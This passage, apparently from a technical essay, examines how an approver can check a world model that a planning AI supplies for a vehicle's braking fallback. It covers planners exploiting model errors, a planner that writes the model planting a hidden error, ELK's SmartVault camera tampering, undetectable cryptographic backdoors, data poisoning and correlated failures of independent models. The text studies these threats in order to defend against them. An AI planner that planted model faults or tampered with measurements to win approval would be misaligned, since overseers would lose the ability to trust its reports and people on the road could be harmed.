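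The network infers only the sum of each block of five actions. Many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state, so the network cannot infer the individual actions from the two states. On TwoRoom, another task with a door between rooms, a network could infer the sum almost perfectly but predicted single actions no better than guessing their average. A check on single actions therefore penalises good plans too. On Wall, that check raised CEM's success rate to 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the check on sums.

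The round-trip check cut CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% and increased planning time by 0.2–3.1%. It improved all seven planners that had lost many problems, five of them by a statistically significant margin. Of the six that had lost few, five did slightly or markedly worse with the check, and Tian and colleagues recommend not using it on planners of this kind.

To see when the check works, write *c* for a plan's predicted cost, *r* for its mismatch and λ for the weight on the mismatch. The model wrongly prefers a bad plan to a good one, so *c*(bad) is below *c*(good). The check reverses that preference if

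λ[*r*(bad) − *r*(good)] > *c*(good) − *c*(bad)

The bad plan must therefore be less consistent with its own prediction than the good plan, by enough to outweigh the model's mistake. The results show that accidental errors often have this property, but it is not guaranteed.

Someone who builds a false model on purpose can make it pass a check that only tests whether the model's predictions agree with the plan. On the wet patch, the supplied model predicts that full braking reduces the speed by 8 m/s every second. A network trained on the supplier's data infers full braking from those speeds. The plan also specifies full braking, so the check finds no mismatch, and the vehicle still crashes. An approver who trained the network on its own records of wet braking would notice that no brake command produces such speeds, but detecting the error would then depend on those records.

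More search may also make the check less reliable. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search iterations to 60, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, although it rose slightly on Cube. The fall on Wall would be consistent with the planner starting to find plans that succeed in the model and pass the check but still fail.

### When two models must disagree

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns from particular models to a general theorem. Let *J*_T(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect if the world behaves as model *T* predicts, with each step's reward multiplied by a further factor γ below 1, so that later steps count for less. Two models *T* and *T*′ are *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

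*J*_T(π) > *J*_T(π′) and *J*_T′(π′) > *J*_T′(π)

Let *T* be the real road and *T*′ the supplied model. Policy π slows to 17 m/s for the wet patch, while π′ stays at 20 m/s. If crashes are far worse than delays, π is better under *T*, but π′ scores higher under *T*′ because it arrives sooner.

The theorem holds for worlds with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that neither model gives every policy the same value and that the two do not rank all policies identically. The set of policies must also contain an open subset, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, every pair of models is exploitable.

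The proof is based on how *J* changes when the action probabilities change slightly. If some change raises *J* under one model and lowers it under the other, small steps in that direction and its opposite give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the models agree there. Because *J* is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement on a small region extends to the whole space, so the models would have to rank all policies identically after all.

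The disagreements extend to policies that a planner might choose, because the theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that are almost deterministic. The theorem does not cover a short list of fixed plans. In one of the paper's examples, with two states and three policies, every possible model gives the same ranking. But the paper gives no general condition for when a finite list is safe in this way.

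Small disagreements may not matter, so the paper also defines ε-exploitability, where each model must prefer its own favourite by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count, is no greater than

*H*(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any next-step event, over all states and actions. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds how far a policy's value can differ between the two models. The models can disagree on a pair of policies by more than ε in each direction only if this bound exceeds ε. Up to horizon *H* it does not, so no such pair exists.

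If ε = 0.5, half of the best reward for one step, and δ = 0.01, so that the models never differ by more than one percentage point, then the square root is √(0.25 + 200), or about 14.15, and *H* is (1.5 + 14.15)/2, or about 7.8 steps. A model ten times as accurate, with δ = 0.001, extends *H* only to about 23 steps. The paper shows that the bound is tight by constructing a pair of two-state models that disagree by more than ε as soon as the horizon exceeds *H*. These short horizons are one argument for keeping plan segments short.

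δ is difficult for an approver to use because it is a maximum, so good average accuracy doesn't lower it. If the supplied model is perfect except at a single state and action, where it gives zero probability to what actually happens, δ is 1 and *H* drops to 1 + ε, here 1.5 steps. δ also doesn't reflect how far apart two predictions are. If both models predict a single next state and the two states differ by one cell on a fine grid, δ is again 1. For such small physical errors, the tube around the predicted braking path is more useful because its radius depends on the distance between the real and the predicted state.

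Nearly every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but the theorem does not imply that a planner will find such a pair. CEM, for example, lost none of the problems it had solved with DINO-WM on PushT and PointMaze. A wrong ranking also does not necessarily make the fallback unreachable. The model may prefer a route that is actually two seconds slower, but the vehicle may be able to stop anywhere on either route.

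A model can also rank plans correctly and still fail to predict a crash. Suppose it assumes braking at 8 m/s² on a road that allows only 5. Approach speeds rank the same by stopping distance under either value, because a slower vehicle always stops sooner, so the model is not exploitable by that measure. But at 20 m/s with 30 m clear ahead, the model predicts a stop in 25 m, while the vehicle needs 40 m and crashes. An approver therefore can't rely on a correct ranking to establish that the fallback works on this segment.

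### A planner that wrote the model

A search can benefit from an error in the model only if it comes across one, but a planner that also wrote the model can put an error where it will be useful. For example, it could make the model accurate everywhere except on 50 m of one road in the rain, and then propose a route that crosses that stretch on a wet day. In a network of 10,000 km, 50 m is one part in 200,000, so the model's average error would hardly change. Some faults can be planted so that no efficient test of the model's behaviour would reveal them.

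Plans could also come to rely on model errors without a deliberate scheme. If developers trained the planner and the model together and rewarded them whenever the approver accepted a fast plan, training would favour any model error that gets fast plans accepted. Some systems use a single network both to predict and to act. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data create common-mode failure, in which the prediction and the choice of action go wrong together.

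How an approver might discover a gap depends on what is wrong with the model. In the simplest case, the model has the right variables but *false dynamics*, so it predicts the wrong values for them. The wet patch and the halved movement on Wall are both examples. Anyone who brakes on the wet patch and records the speed will see the error.

Hansen and Wang describe a version of this problem that is especially bad for fallbacks, in which the predicted future looks plausible but barely depends on the action. Such a model predicts much the same future whether or not the vehicle brakes, so if that future is harmless, a fallback that does nothing would pass the check. They test for this by shuffling the actions among test examples and checking whether the prediction error changes. The model can also represent the current scene wrongly before it predicts anything. In one of their examples, the model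 reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.

*Missing variables* are harder to notice. Suppose the model tracks speed and clear distance but not brake temperature. After a long descent, hot brakes might slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s would take 67 m. Records of ordinary driving fit the model well because the brakes are usually cool. A planner that can predict this heating can choose a route with a long descent just before the place where the vehicle may need to stop. An error bound measured with cool brakes no longer holds there, even though the speed and clear distance are ordinary.

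Wang and colleagues distinguish between a state that is sufficient for the task and one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same expected reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. The risk of leaving out that information is greatest in models that learn only what is needed to predict reward, such as the one in the game-playing system MuZero. Even a variable that the planner dropped on purpose looks like a sensible simplification, because every model leaves out almost everything about the world.

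### Correct readings and a lost fallback

A model can also predict every sensor reading correctly when the fallback is no longer available. Suppose the plan includes restarting the brake controller, and after the restart the pressure gauge stays frozen at 10 bar while the pressure the fallback needs leaks away. The model predicts a reading of 10 bar, and the gauge shows 10 bar. If the model predicts only readings, its prediction is correct, and the approver makes the mistake by assuming the reading shows the real pressure. Comparing predictions with logged readings will never expose this mistake, no matter how long the log is.

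*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates locks and other devices to protect a diamond. A trained predictor takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search finds the actions whose video looks best. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. The predictor is accurate throughout, and nobody built it to deceive.

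More cameras would make tampering harder, and the report recommends having many independent sensors. But it does not rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system may find plans that fool them all, and because it is an unstable arrangement to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

The alternative is to get the answer from the predictor itself. It must somehow represent the doctoring of a camera to forecast what the camera will show, so developers could train a second output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from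 the video. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people, which is when the answer matters. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

The report considers several ways of producing better labels, such as having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened, or giving people AI assistants that improve their understanding of the world. Under either method, a reporter could reason as well as the best-informed person and still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. The report deliberately sets a severe standard, rejecting a method if there is a single conceivable counterexample. The failures therefore show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research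 Center's announcement of the work, locates the core difficulty in translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu later tried to avoid the translation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using the predictor's internal workings to explain why the diamond appears on camera in cases known to be free of tampering. Normally it appears because light reflects off a stable object. If a new plan also leads to a picture of a diamond, the method checks whether the same explanation applies. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer holds. For the vehicle, the method would check whether the gauge will read 10 bar because the pressure is 10 bar. The proposal still lacked an adequate definition of an explanation and a way to find one in a large network,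 and according to the paper there is a good chance that finding one will prove impossible.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced four text datasets in which all the measurements indicate a good outcome and the task is to tell whether the outcome was real. The techniques tested beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

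In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an answer as honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. They prove that if the system can learn to predict mistakes the evaluator makes during training, every system that performs optimally under that training will give the answers the evaluator would accept, and so will be dishonest. Even with perfect feedback during training, the result may be a dishonest system if the evaluator would err in some situation outside the training data and the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform equally well on that data.

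The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how likely honesty is. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour honest systems for other reasons, such as by inspecting their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the translation problem that the original report found hardest. For an approver, the result means that a planner's record of truthful answers about brakes people could inspect is weak evidence that its answers about brakes they can't inspect are truthful.

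When the planner writes the model, the approver may be questioning the wrong system, because the planner can know that the brakes are gone and supply a model that omits this. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering. Their argument is persuasive for a detailed video of a room, but it fails for the frozen gauge. A model that contains only the rule "the gauge reads 10 bar" is correct before and after the leak, and it has no representation of the pressure for a reporter to translate.

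## Testing the supplied model against data

An approver that cannot rely on the planner's answers can still compare the supplied model's predictions with measurements. How much the approver learns about the fallback depends on where it takes the measurements.

### Rare gaps and average error

Suppose the plan is certain to reach the wet patch, but the approver tests the model on drives picked at random from ordinary traffic, and only one drive in 10,000 includes braking there. The probability that 10,000 independent tests all miss the patch is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. In general, if a fraction *p* of drives would reveal a gap in the model, *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a 95% chance of finding the patch takes about 30,000 tests.

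The approver has to look at the largest errors, because the average can hide a failure even when a test hits the patch. One 15 m error in stopping distance among 10,000 drives adds 1.5 mm to the mean error, too little to notice beside the ordinary scatter in stopping distances.

A low error rate over all drives only weakly limits the error rate on drives like the planned one. If a fraction *q* of the test drives resemble the planned one and the model fails on a fraction ε of all drives, every failure could be among those that resemble the plan, making the failure rate there as high as ε/*q*. If *q* is one in 10,000, the approver would need ε below one in 200,000 to conclude that the model fails on at most 5% of drives like the planned one. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 random drives without a failure. Braking on the patch 59 times without a failure would support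 the same conclusion, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

Fallback reachability is an even stricter requirement because it must also hold between the tested states. If the error in the braking rate changed by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, measurements every 10 m would ensure that the error at any point between them was within 0.5 m/s² of the nearest measured error. But the error can jump at the edge of a wet patch, and a planted error can change arbitrarily sharply. A test grid also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten values each of speed, position, load, wetness, tyre wear and brake temperature make a million combinations.

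### Tests along the plan and along the fallback

The approver learns far more from each test by choosing where to run it. The tests have to include the fallback's actions as well as the plan's states. A vehicle that follows the plan crosses the wet patch at a steady 20 m/s, so a hundred such drives would agree with the supplied model without testing its braking figure.

Braking from each checkpoint tests the supplied model only on the first stretch of road after the checkpoint. Stopping on a dry road takes 25 m, so with checkpoints 500 m apart, these tests cover 5% of the route. Starting a braking test every 25 m covers the whole route and takes 20 tests for each segment between checkpoints.

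| Test | What it compares with the model | Finds a wet patch in mid-segment? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random drives | Mostly other roads | With probability 63% |
| 100 drives along the plan | Steady driving | No |
| Braking from each checkpoint | The first 25 m or so of each segment | No |
| Braking from every 25 m | The whole segment | Yes, if the road is wet on the day |

Each test should run until the vehicle stops, because the model's error on the wet patch is tiny at first and could be mistaken for measurement error. Liu and colleagues similarly note that steps that are each safe locally can still add up to an unsafe trajectory.

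The approver should test after the planner has committed to a plan, because a planner that knows which roads the approver has tested can propose an untested one. Letting the planner resubmit after a rejection also raises the risk. If each round of testing has a 5% chance of approving a bad plan, a planner that submits 20 bad plans in turn has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one approved. The approver can bring the total risk back to 5% by allowing each plan a risk of 0.25%, provided that every plan gets fresh tests. This raises the number of successful braking tests required per plan from 59 to 117.

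These tests are also of limited use if the weather changes afterwards, which is one reason for a vehicle to test its brakes shortly before relying on them.

### Checking measurements from an untrusted supplier

The approver may be unable to take so many measurements, while the supplier has a fleet of vehicles and years of records. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked how a *verifier* with little data can check a model with the help of a *prover* that has much more data and may lie. Here the approver would be the verifier, and the planner or its supplier would be the prover. A model's error is the probability that it gives the wrong answer for an input drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

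If a nearly perfect model is known to exist, the verifier can test the one it receives. Telling an error above η from one clearly below it takes on the order of 1/η² random samples, however complicated the model is. The problem is harder when even the best available kind of model makes mistakes, because the verifier then needs evidence about models it hasn't seen. A model that is wrong 15% of the time may be the best anyone could have produced, or the prover may have supplied a poor model and claimed it was the best.

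One of the paper's protocols has the prover do most of the measuring. For the vehicle, the question might be whether it can stop within 30 m from a given state. The verifier first measures the answer for *k* random states itself. It mixes these with many more states that it has not measured, shuffles all *m* of them and sends them to the prover, which returns an answer for each. If any answer contradicts one of the verifier's measurements, the verifier rejects everything. Otherwise it trains its own model on all the answers.

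The prover can't tell which states the verifier has measured. If it gives *t* false answers, the probability that none of them falls on a measured state is at most (1 − *k*/*m*)^*t*, which is less than e^(−*kt*/*m*). The verifier chooses

*k* = 4 ln(2/δ)/η

so that a prover that falsifies more than a fraction η/4 of the answers escapes with probability below δ/2. The other δ/2 covers bad luck in the training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier either rejects or ends up with a model whose error is at most η above that of the best model of the chosen kind. For η of one in 10,000 and δ of 5%, *k* is about 147,600. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the model is, whereas the number of measurements needed to learn the model without a prover does.

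For one family of functions in the paper, the verifier needs roughly the square root of the number of samples that learning takes, but for another it needs about as many as learning does. Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues later showed in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) that on the order of 1/η labelled examples are enough for any class of yes-or-no functions if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. Their protocols for provers with more realistic computing power assume that all inputs are equally likely.

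These guarantees don't protect the fallback on the wet patch. With η at one in 10,000, a model could be wrong every time the vehicle brakes on the patch and still meet the guarantee. The prover could also lie about a single state with little risk, because the verifier catches one false answer among *m* with probability only *k*/*m*. That is 15% when *m* is a million, and learning to this precision takes far more answers. A second prover with opposing interests might point out the lie, but a single prover has no reason to. A cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the training program as promised wouldn't help either. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, such a proof doesn't detect skewed training data, and a correctly executed program can still produce a poor model.

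The approver can improve the test by choosing the distribution. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, designed a certificate that a supplier publishes once and every user checks against their own data. Many training algorithms run a series of statistical queries on the data, each depending on the earlier answers. Answering *k* such queries reliably takes a number of samples that grows roughly with √*k*, because each answer can lead the next query towards chance patterns in the sample. The certificate lists the answers the supplier obtained. The user replays the algorithm with these answers and then checks them all in one batch, which takes on the order of log(*k*)/τ² samples for a tolerance of τ. For a million queries, √*k* is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of *k* is about 14.

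If the check succeeds, the model is valid for the user's distribution with high probability, even if the supplier trained it on quite different data. An approver could therefore use the states along the plan and its fallback as the distribution. A wet patch 50 m long makes up 10% of a 500 m segment, so errors there would show in the average. But a level crossing 4 m wide, where the vehicle must not stop, makes up only 0.8%, so a model that is wrong there could still pass a check with a tolerance of 1%.

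Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) begin *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* by asking how to trust a learned model on one particular input, which is the question that matters more to an approver. A model can prove its answer correct only if a rule settles which answer is right. Such a rule exists for arithmetic but not for stopping distances on a wet road.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

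If random tests are likely to miss a planted error, searching the model for inputs that produce odd behaviour and examining its weights can fail too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as states from which the vehicle can and can't stop. A supplier with a secret key can alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants. To anyone without the key, the classifier looks like an honestly trained one.

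The first result is about *black-box* inspection, in which the inspector can run the model on any inputs but can't look inside. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A supplier can then put a backdoor into any classifier, and no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so the altered model is just as accurate on ordinary data. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. Someone who sees a few of the altered inputs still can't make new ones.

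In *white-box* inspection, the inspector also has the weights and the training data. Here the 2022 paper covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer:

- Random Fourier feature networks combine randomly chosen waves and train only the final layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers make similar assumptions.
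- Random ReLU networks use a simpler function in place of the waves. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

In both cases, the supplier runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Unlike with the signature version, anybody who sees a single altered input next to the original can work out the key to these backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks. Earlier extensions relied on a form of program obfuscation that is still far from practical.

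Several natural countermeasures are weak. A proof that the supplier trained the model correctly is not enough unless it also covers the random numbers used in training, which the approver could supply or the two could generate jointly. Even then, the proof is useful only if the approver specified the training, and approvers often rely on the supplier for that expertise. Retraining the model a little may do nothing, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function and doesn't change under further gradient descent, the standard training method. Averaging the model's answers over slightly perturbed inputs can neutralise a backdoor if the perturbations are much larger than the supplier's alterations, but a supplier that knows the size of the perturbations in advance can make larger alterations.

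The attack extends beyond theory and beyond classifiers. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) report in *When the World Lies* that tampered world models passed the ordinary checks on clean data that a user would run before deployment.

The theorem implies that if the supplied model is a large network from an untrusted source, an approver's failure to find backdoors is not good evidence that there are none. But a braking equation with one adjustable number is too simple to contain a hidden exception.

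The approver can still catch the supplier, because the theorem concerns inspectors who do not know which inputs to check, and the plan identifies those inputs. Suppose one row of the braking table describes a state that activates a backdoor. The model then gives its false answer on that row, and a braking test in that state exposes the error, even if the approver does not know the key or suspect a backdoor. This works only if the approver tests the model on exactly the inputs that the certificate uses. If the model also takes in live camera images during the drive, a trigger could first appear after approval, when the tests are over.

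### When the attacker controls only the data

An honest supplier may have trained its model on data that somebody else poisoned. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such an attacker has less power than a dishonest supplier. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and this rule can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training produces a model that follows the rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples alone. A defender with as many labelled examples, of both triggers and harmless inputs, can therefore run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

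Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacked models told new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed the rule with 85–93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the attacked models and the defenders all stayed close to 50%, which is chance. The attacked models had largely memorised their training examples (82–87% accuracy) but had not learned the rule.

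The result covers reconstructing a rule from known examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A defender who has never seen a trigger must first find some. In another experiment, the rule required several secret strings to appear together, and an existing search tool proposed likely triggers to the defender. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

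Kaneko's result is consistent with the 2022 theorem, because the theorem's backdoors enter through the random numbers or direct changes to the model, and Kaneko's proof excludes both. The result offers some reassurance to an approver that trusts the supplier and worries about the data, but none if the planner wrote the model, since the planner then also controls the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

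In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give a more general reply to the theorem, which is that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the defender picks a random number, say 47, and asks the program for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. If the program correctly returns 67 and 83, the defender then asks for 67 + 83, which should give 50. Each of the three calls goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most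 common result, which is almost certain to be correct. This works even if the program is wrong about 20 + 30 itself, because the defender never asks for that sum directly.

The paper extends this to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. For example, stopping distance on a uniform surface is linear in the square of the speed, so the model can take the squared speed as an input. To estimate the answer for a chosen state, the defender draws two random states that lie on a straight line with it, asks the model about both and extends the line through their answers to the chosen state. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. Each of the two states, considered alone, is uniformly random over the whole range, so a supplier that corrupted only rare inputs can't affect most of the draws. Adding noise to the chosen state doesn't give this protection,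 because it queries only nearby states, all of which the supplier could have corrupted.

The defender needs no measurements for this step, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But in the basic version, the errors can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs, so a model with five inputs that is right to within 1 cm almost everywhere gives answers that are reliable only to within 1 m.

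Here, average accuracy does lead to a guarantee for every input, under certain conditions. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the approver can easily test with random samples. The real world must also have the right structure. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and "Fourier-heavy" functions, a class that includes shallow decision trees and yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few inputs. Finally, the defender must know how the inputs are distributed, for example that they are uniform. The approver can sometimes test for the required structure but in general has to assume it. This assumption is at least about the real world, which the supplier doesn't control.

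The guarantee may not protect the fallback, because it is only that the corrected answer will be close to what a clean model of the assumed form would give, and that answer can be wrong. If braking follows the linear rule on every road except the wet patch, the clean model still gives 25 m for the patch, and the vehicle crashes. Even if an honest supplier had measured the patch and built the correct 40 m into its model as a special case, the procedure would discard it, because it treats a true exception the same way as a backdoor.

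## Checking the fallback in an independently built model

Besides testing the supplied model, an approver can repeat the whole check in a second model that the planner had no part in making. If the second model includes the wet patch, the plan fails that check, whatever the supplied model predicts.

### Running the plan in both models

The approver starts from the vehicle's measured state and applies the plan's actions in the second model. It then runs the fallback in that model from every checkpoint, and from closely spaced points between checkpoints, until the vehicle stops or crashes. It approves the segment only if every run in both models ends in a safe state without a failure. The fallback must be the same in both models.

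Each run has to start from a state that the second model predicts. Suppose the plan's throttle setting brings the vehicle to 20 m/s in the supplied model but to 21 m/s in the second, because the second model includes a slight downhill slope. Braking at 7 m/s², the vehicle needs 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s and 31.5 m from 21 m/s. With 30 m clear ahead, an approver that copied the starting speed from the supplied model would record a pass, although the second model predicts a crash. If the plan is a rule such as "steer towards the middle of the lane", the approver should run the rule and not a recording of the steering. Recorded steering doesn't correct for small differences between the models, which build up until the vehicle leaves the road, even if the rule would have kept it on.

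The second check also rejects some good plans. If each model wrongly rejects 3% of them, the pair rejects between 3% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

### When the models disagree

If the fallback works in one model and fails in the other, the approver rejects the segment. It doesn't need to determine which model is right, because the vehicle can fall back at the checkpoint it has been cleared to reach. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two control systems that followed this rule. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a delay and the crew used backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

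Averaging the models would be a mistake. If the braking deceleration is 8 m/s² in one model and 5 m/s² in another, the average is 6.5 m/s², which predicts that a vehicle travelling at 19 m/s will stop in 27.8 m. On the wet patch, the vehicle needs 36.1 m. A majority vote is no better if two models built from dry-weather records can override the one that includes rain.

Engineers who test driving software in simulators often use the opposite rule. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined two simulators with different physics, a method called *digital siblings*, to predict failures in a third, more faithful simulator. The method multiplies the two failure probabilities, so a road on which the software fails in half the runs in one simulator and a fifth of the runs in the other scores only 10%. This makes sense for engineers who want to use scarce field tests on faults that are probably real.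 For an approver, missing a failure is the more serious mistake, so a road on which the software fails half the time in either simulator should not pass.

Disagreements between models are likely to be common. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) shows a lane-keeping system on the same 70 m road in three simulators. The system stays in its lane in one and leaves it in the other two. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator held up across simulators, compared with 70% when the search used several at once. The single-simulator search was partly finding quirks of the simulator, much as a planner finds model errors that favour its plan. A simulator can also give different results on repeated runs of the same test, so the approver should run each test several times and treat a failure in any run as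 a failure of the test.

The two models can give the same verdict and still disagree about the fallback. If the supplied model predicts a stop in 25 m and the second predicts 29 m, the fallback passes in both, but at least one prediction is materially wrong. The approver should investigate the difference before relying on either model, for instance with a braking test.

### Why the second model can be coarse

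The planner needs a detailed model because it has to compare thousands of routes. The approver's model only has to cover the fallback, which for the vehicle means a range for how hard the brakes work, how soon they engage and how much clear road there is.

Suppose the approver's own records show that loaded vehicles of this type brake at between 4 and 9 m/s². From 20 m/s, the stopping distance is then between 22 and 50 m. Only 30 m is clear ahead, so the approver rejects the plan. The supplied figure of 8 m/s² is within the range, so the second model doesn't contradict it, but it gives no reason to believe that the brakes will reach that figure on this particular road. Using the same range, the approver would approve a plan at up to about 15.5 m/s, or 14.3 m/s if the brakes may take up to 0.3 seconds to engage.

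A model like this is much easier to build independently because it needs no fleet data from the supplier and no trained network. A person can also read all of it. When it is wrong, it tends to be wrong safely, by rejecting plans that would have worked. But hot brakes may slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², which is below the model's range. The vehicle then needs 37.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, yet the model approves that speed with 30 m clear. Running both models does not help if neither accounts for brake temperature.

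### What independence consists of

Two models from different companies can still share whatever hides the wet patch, so it is more useful to ask whether each part of the model was built independently.

| Part | How both models could miss the wet patch if they share it |
|---|---|
| Data | Both rely on the same braking records, all from dry days |
| Designers | The same people, or people with the same training, overlook rain in both |
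| Code | Both call the same friction library, which assumes a dry surface unless told otherwise |
| Sensors | Both take road wetness from the same faulty instrument |
| Training method | Both minimise average error, so a rare patch has almost no weight |
| Access by the planner | The planner can run the second model too, and searches for a road on which both are wrong |

Only the last row can undo the others. Two models with nothing in common will still be wrong in some of the same situations, and a planner that can run both models can search for those situations.

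### The cost of correlated errors

Suppose each model misses a fault with probability *p*. Let *X* be 1 if the first model misses it and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the same for the second. Each has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). If their correlation is ρ, their covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The product *XY* is 1 only when both models miss the fault, and its mean is the product of the two means plus the covariance. Therefore

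P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each model misses a fault with probability *p* = 0.01 and the misses are independent, both models miss the same fault with probability 0.0001. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that probability is 0.0001 + 0.00495, or about 0.005, about 50 times as high.

Dividing by *p* gives *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), the probability that the second model misses a fault the first has missed. This probability is never less than ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, a second model at best halves the number of missed faults, however accurate the two models become.

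Such a correlation can arise without any contact between the builders. Suppose 98% of faults are obvious enough that every model catches them, and each model has an independent 50% chance of missing each of the other 2%. Each model then misses 1% of all faults, and both miss 2% × ½ × ½, or 0.5%. This is almost the same result as before, and it arises entirely because some faults are harder to catch than others.

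In this example, a third model would halve the misses again, to 0.25%. But the pairwise correlation would be about the same if every model missed the same 0.5% of faults and each missed a further 0.5% independently, and a third model would then hardly help. An approver therefore can't tell from the correlation between two models whether a third is worth buying.

The formula also assumes that faults are accidental. If the planner planted the fault, the supplied model is certain to miss it, so the probability that both models miss it is the probability that the second one does. If the planner chooses one of the subtle faults, that probability is a half.

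An approver could estimate the correlation by running both models on known faults. On 1,000 faults like those in the formula's example, the approver would expect both models to miss about five of the same faults if the correlation were 0.5, and usually none if the models were independent. The approver would learn little about planted faults this way, because nobody has catalogued them.

### Separately written programs

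Many world models are programs, and the best-known evidence on whether separately written programs fail together comes from an experiment by Knight and Leveson. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

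Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

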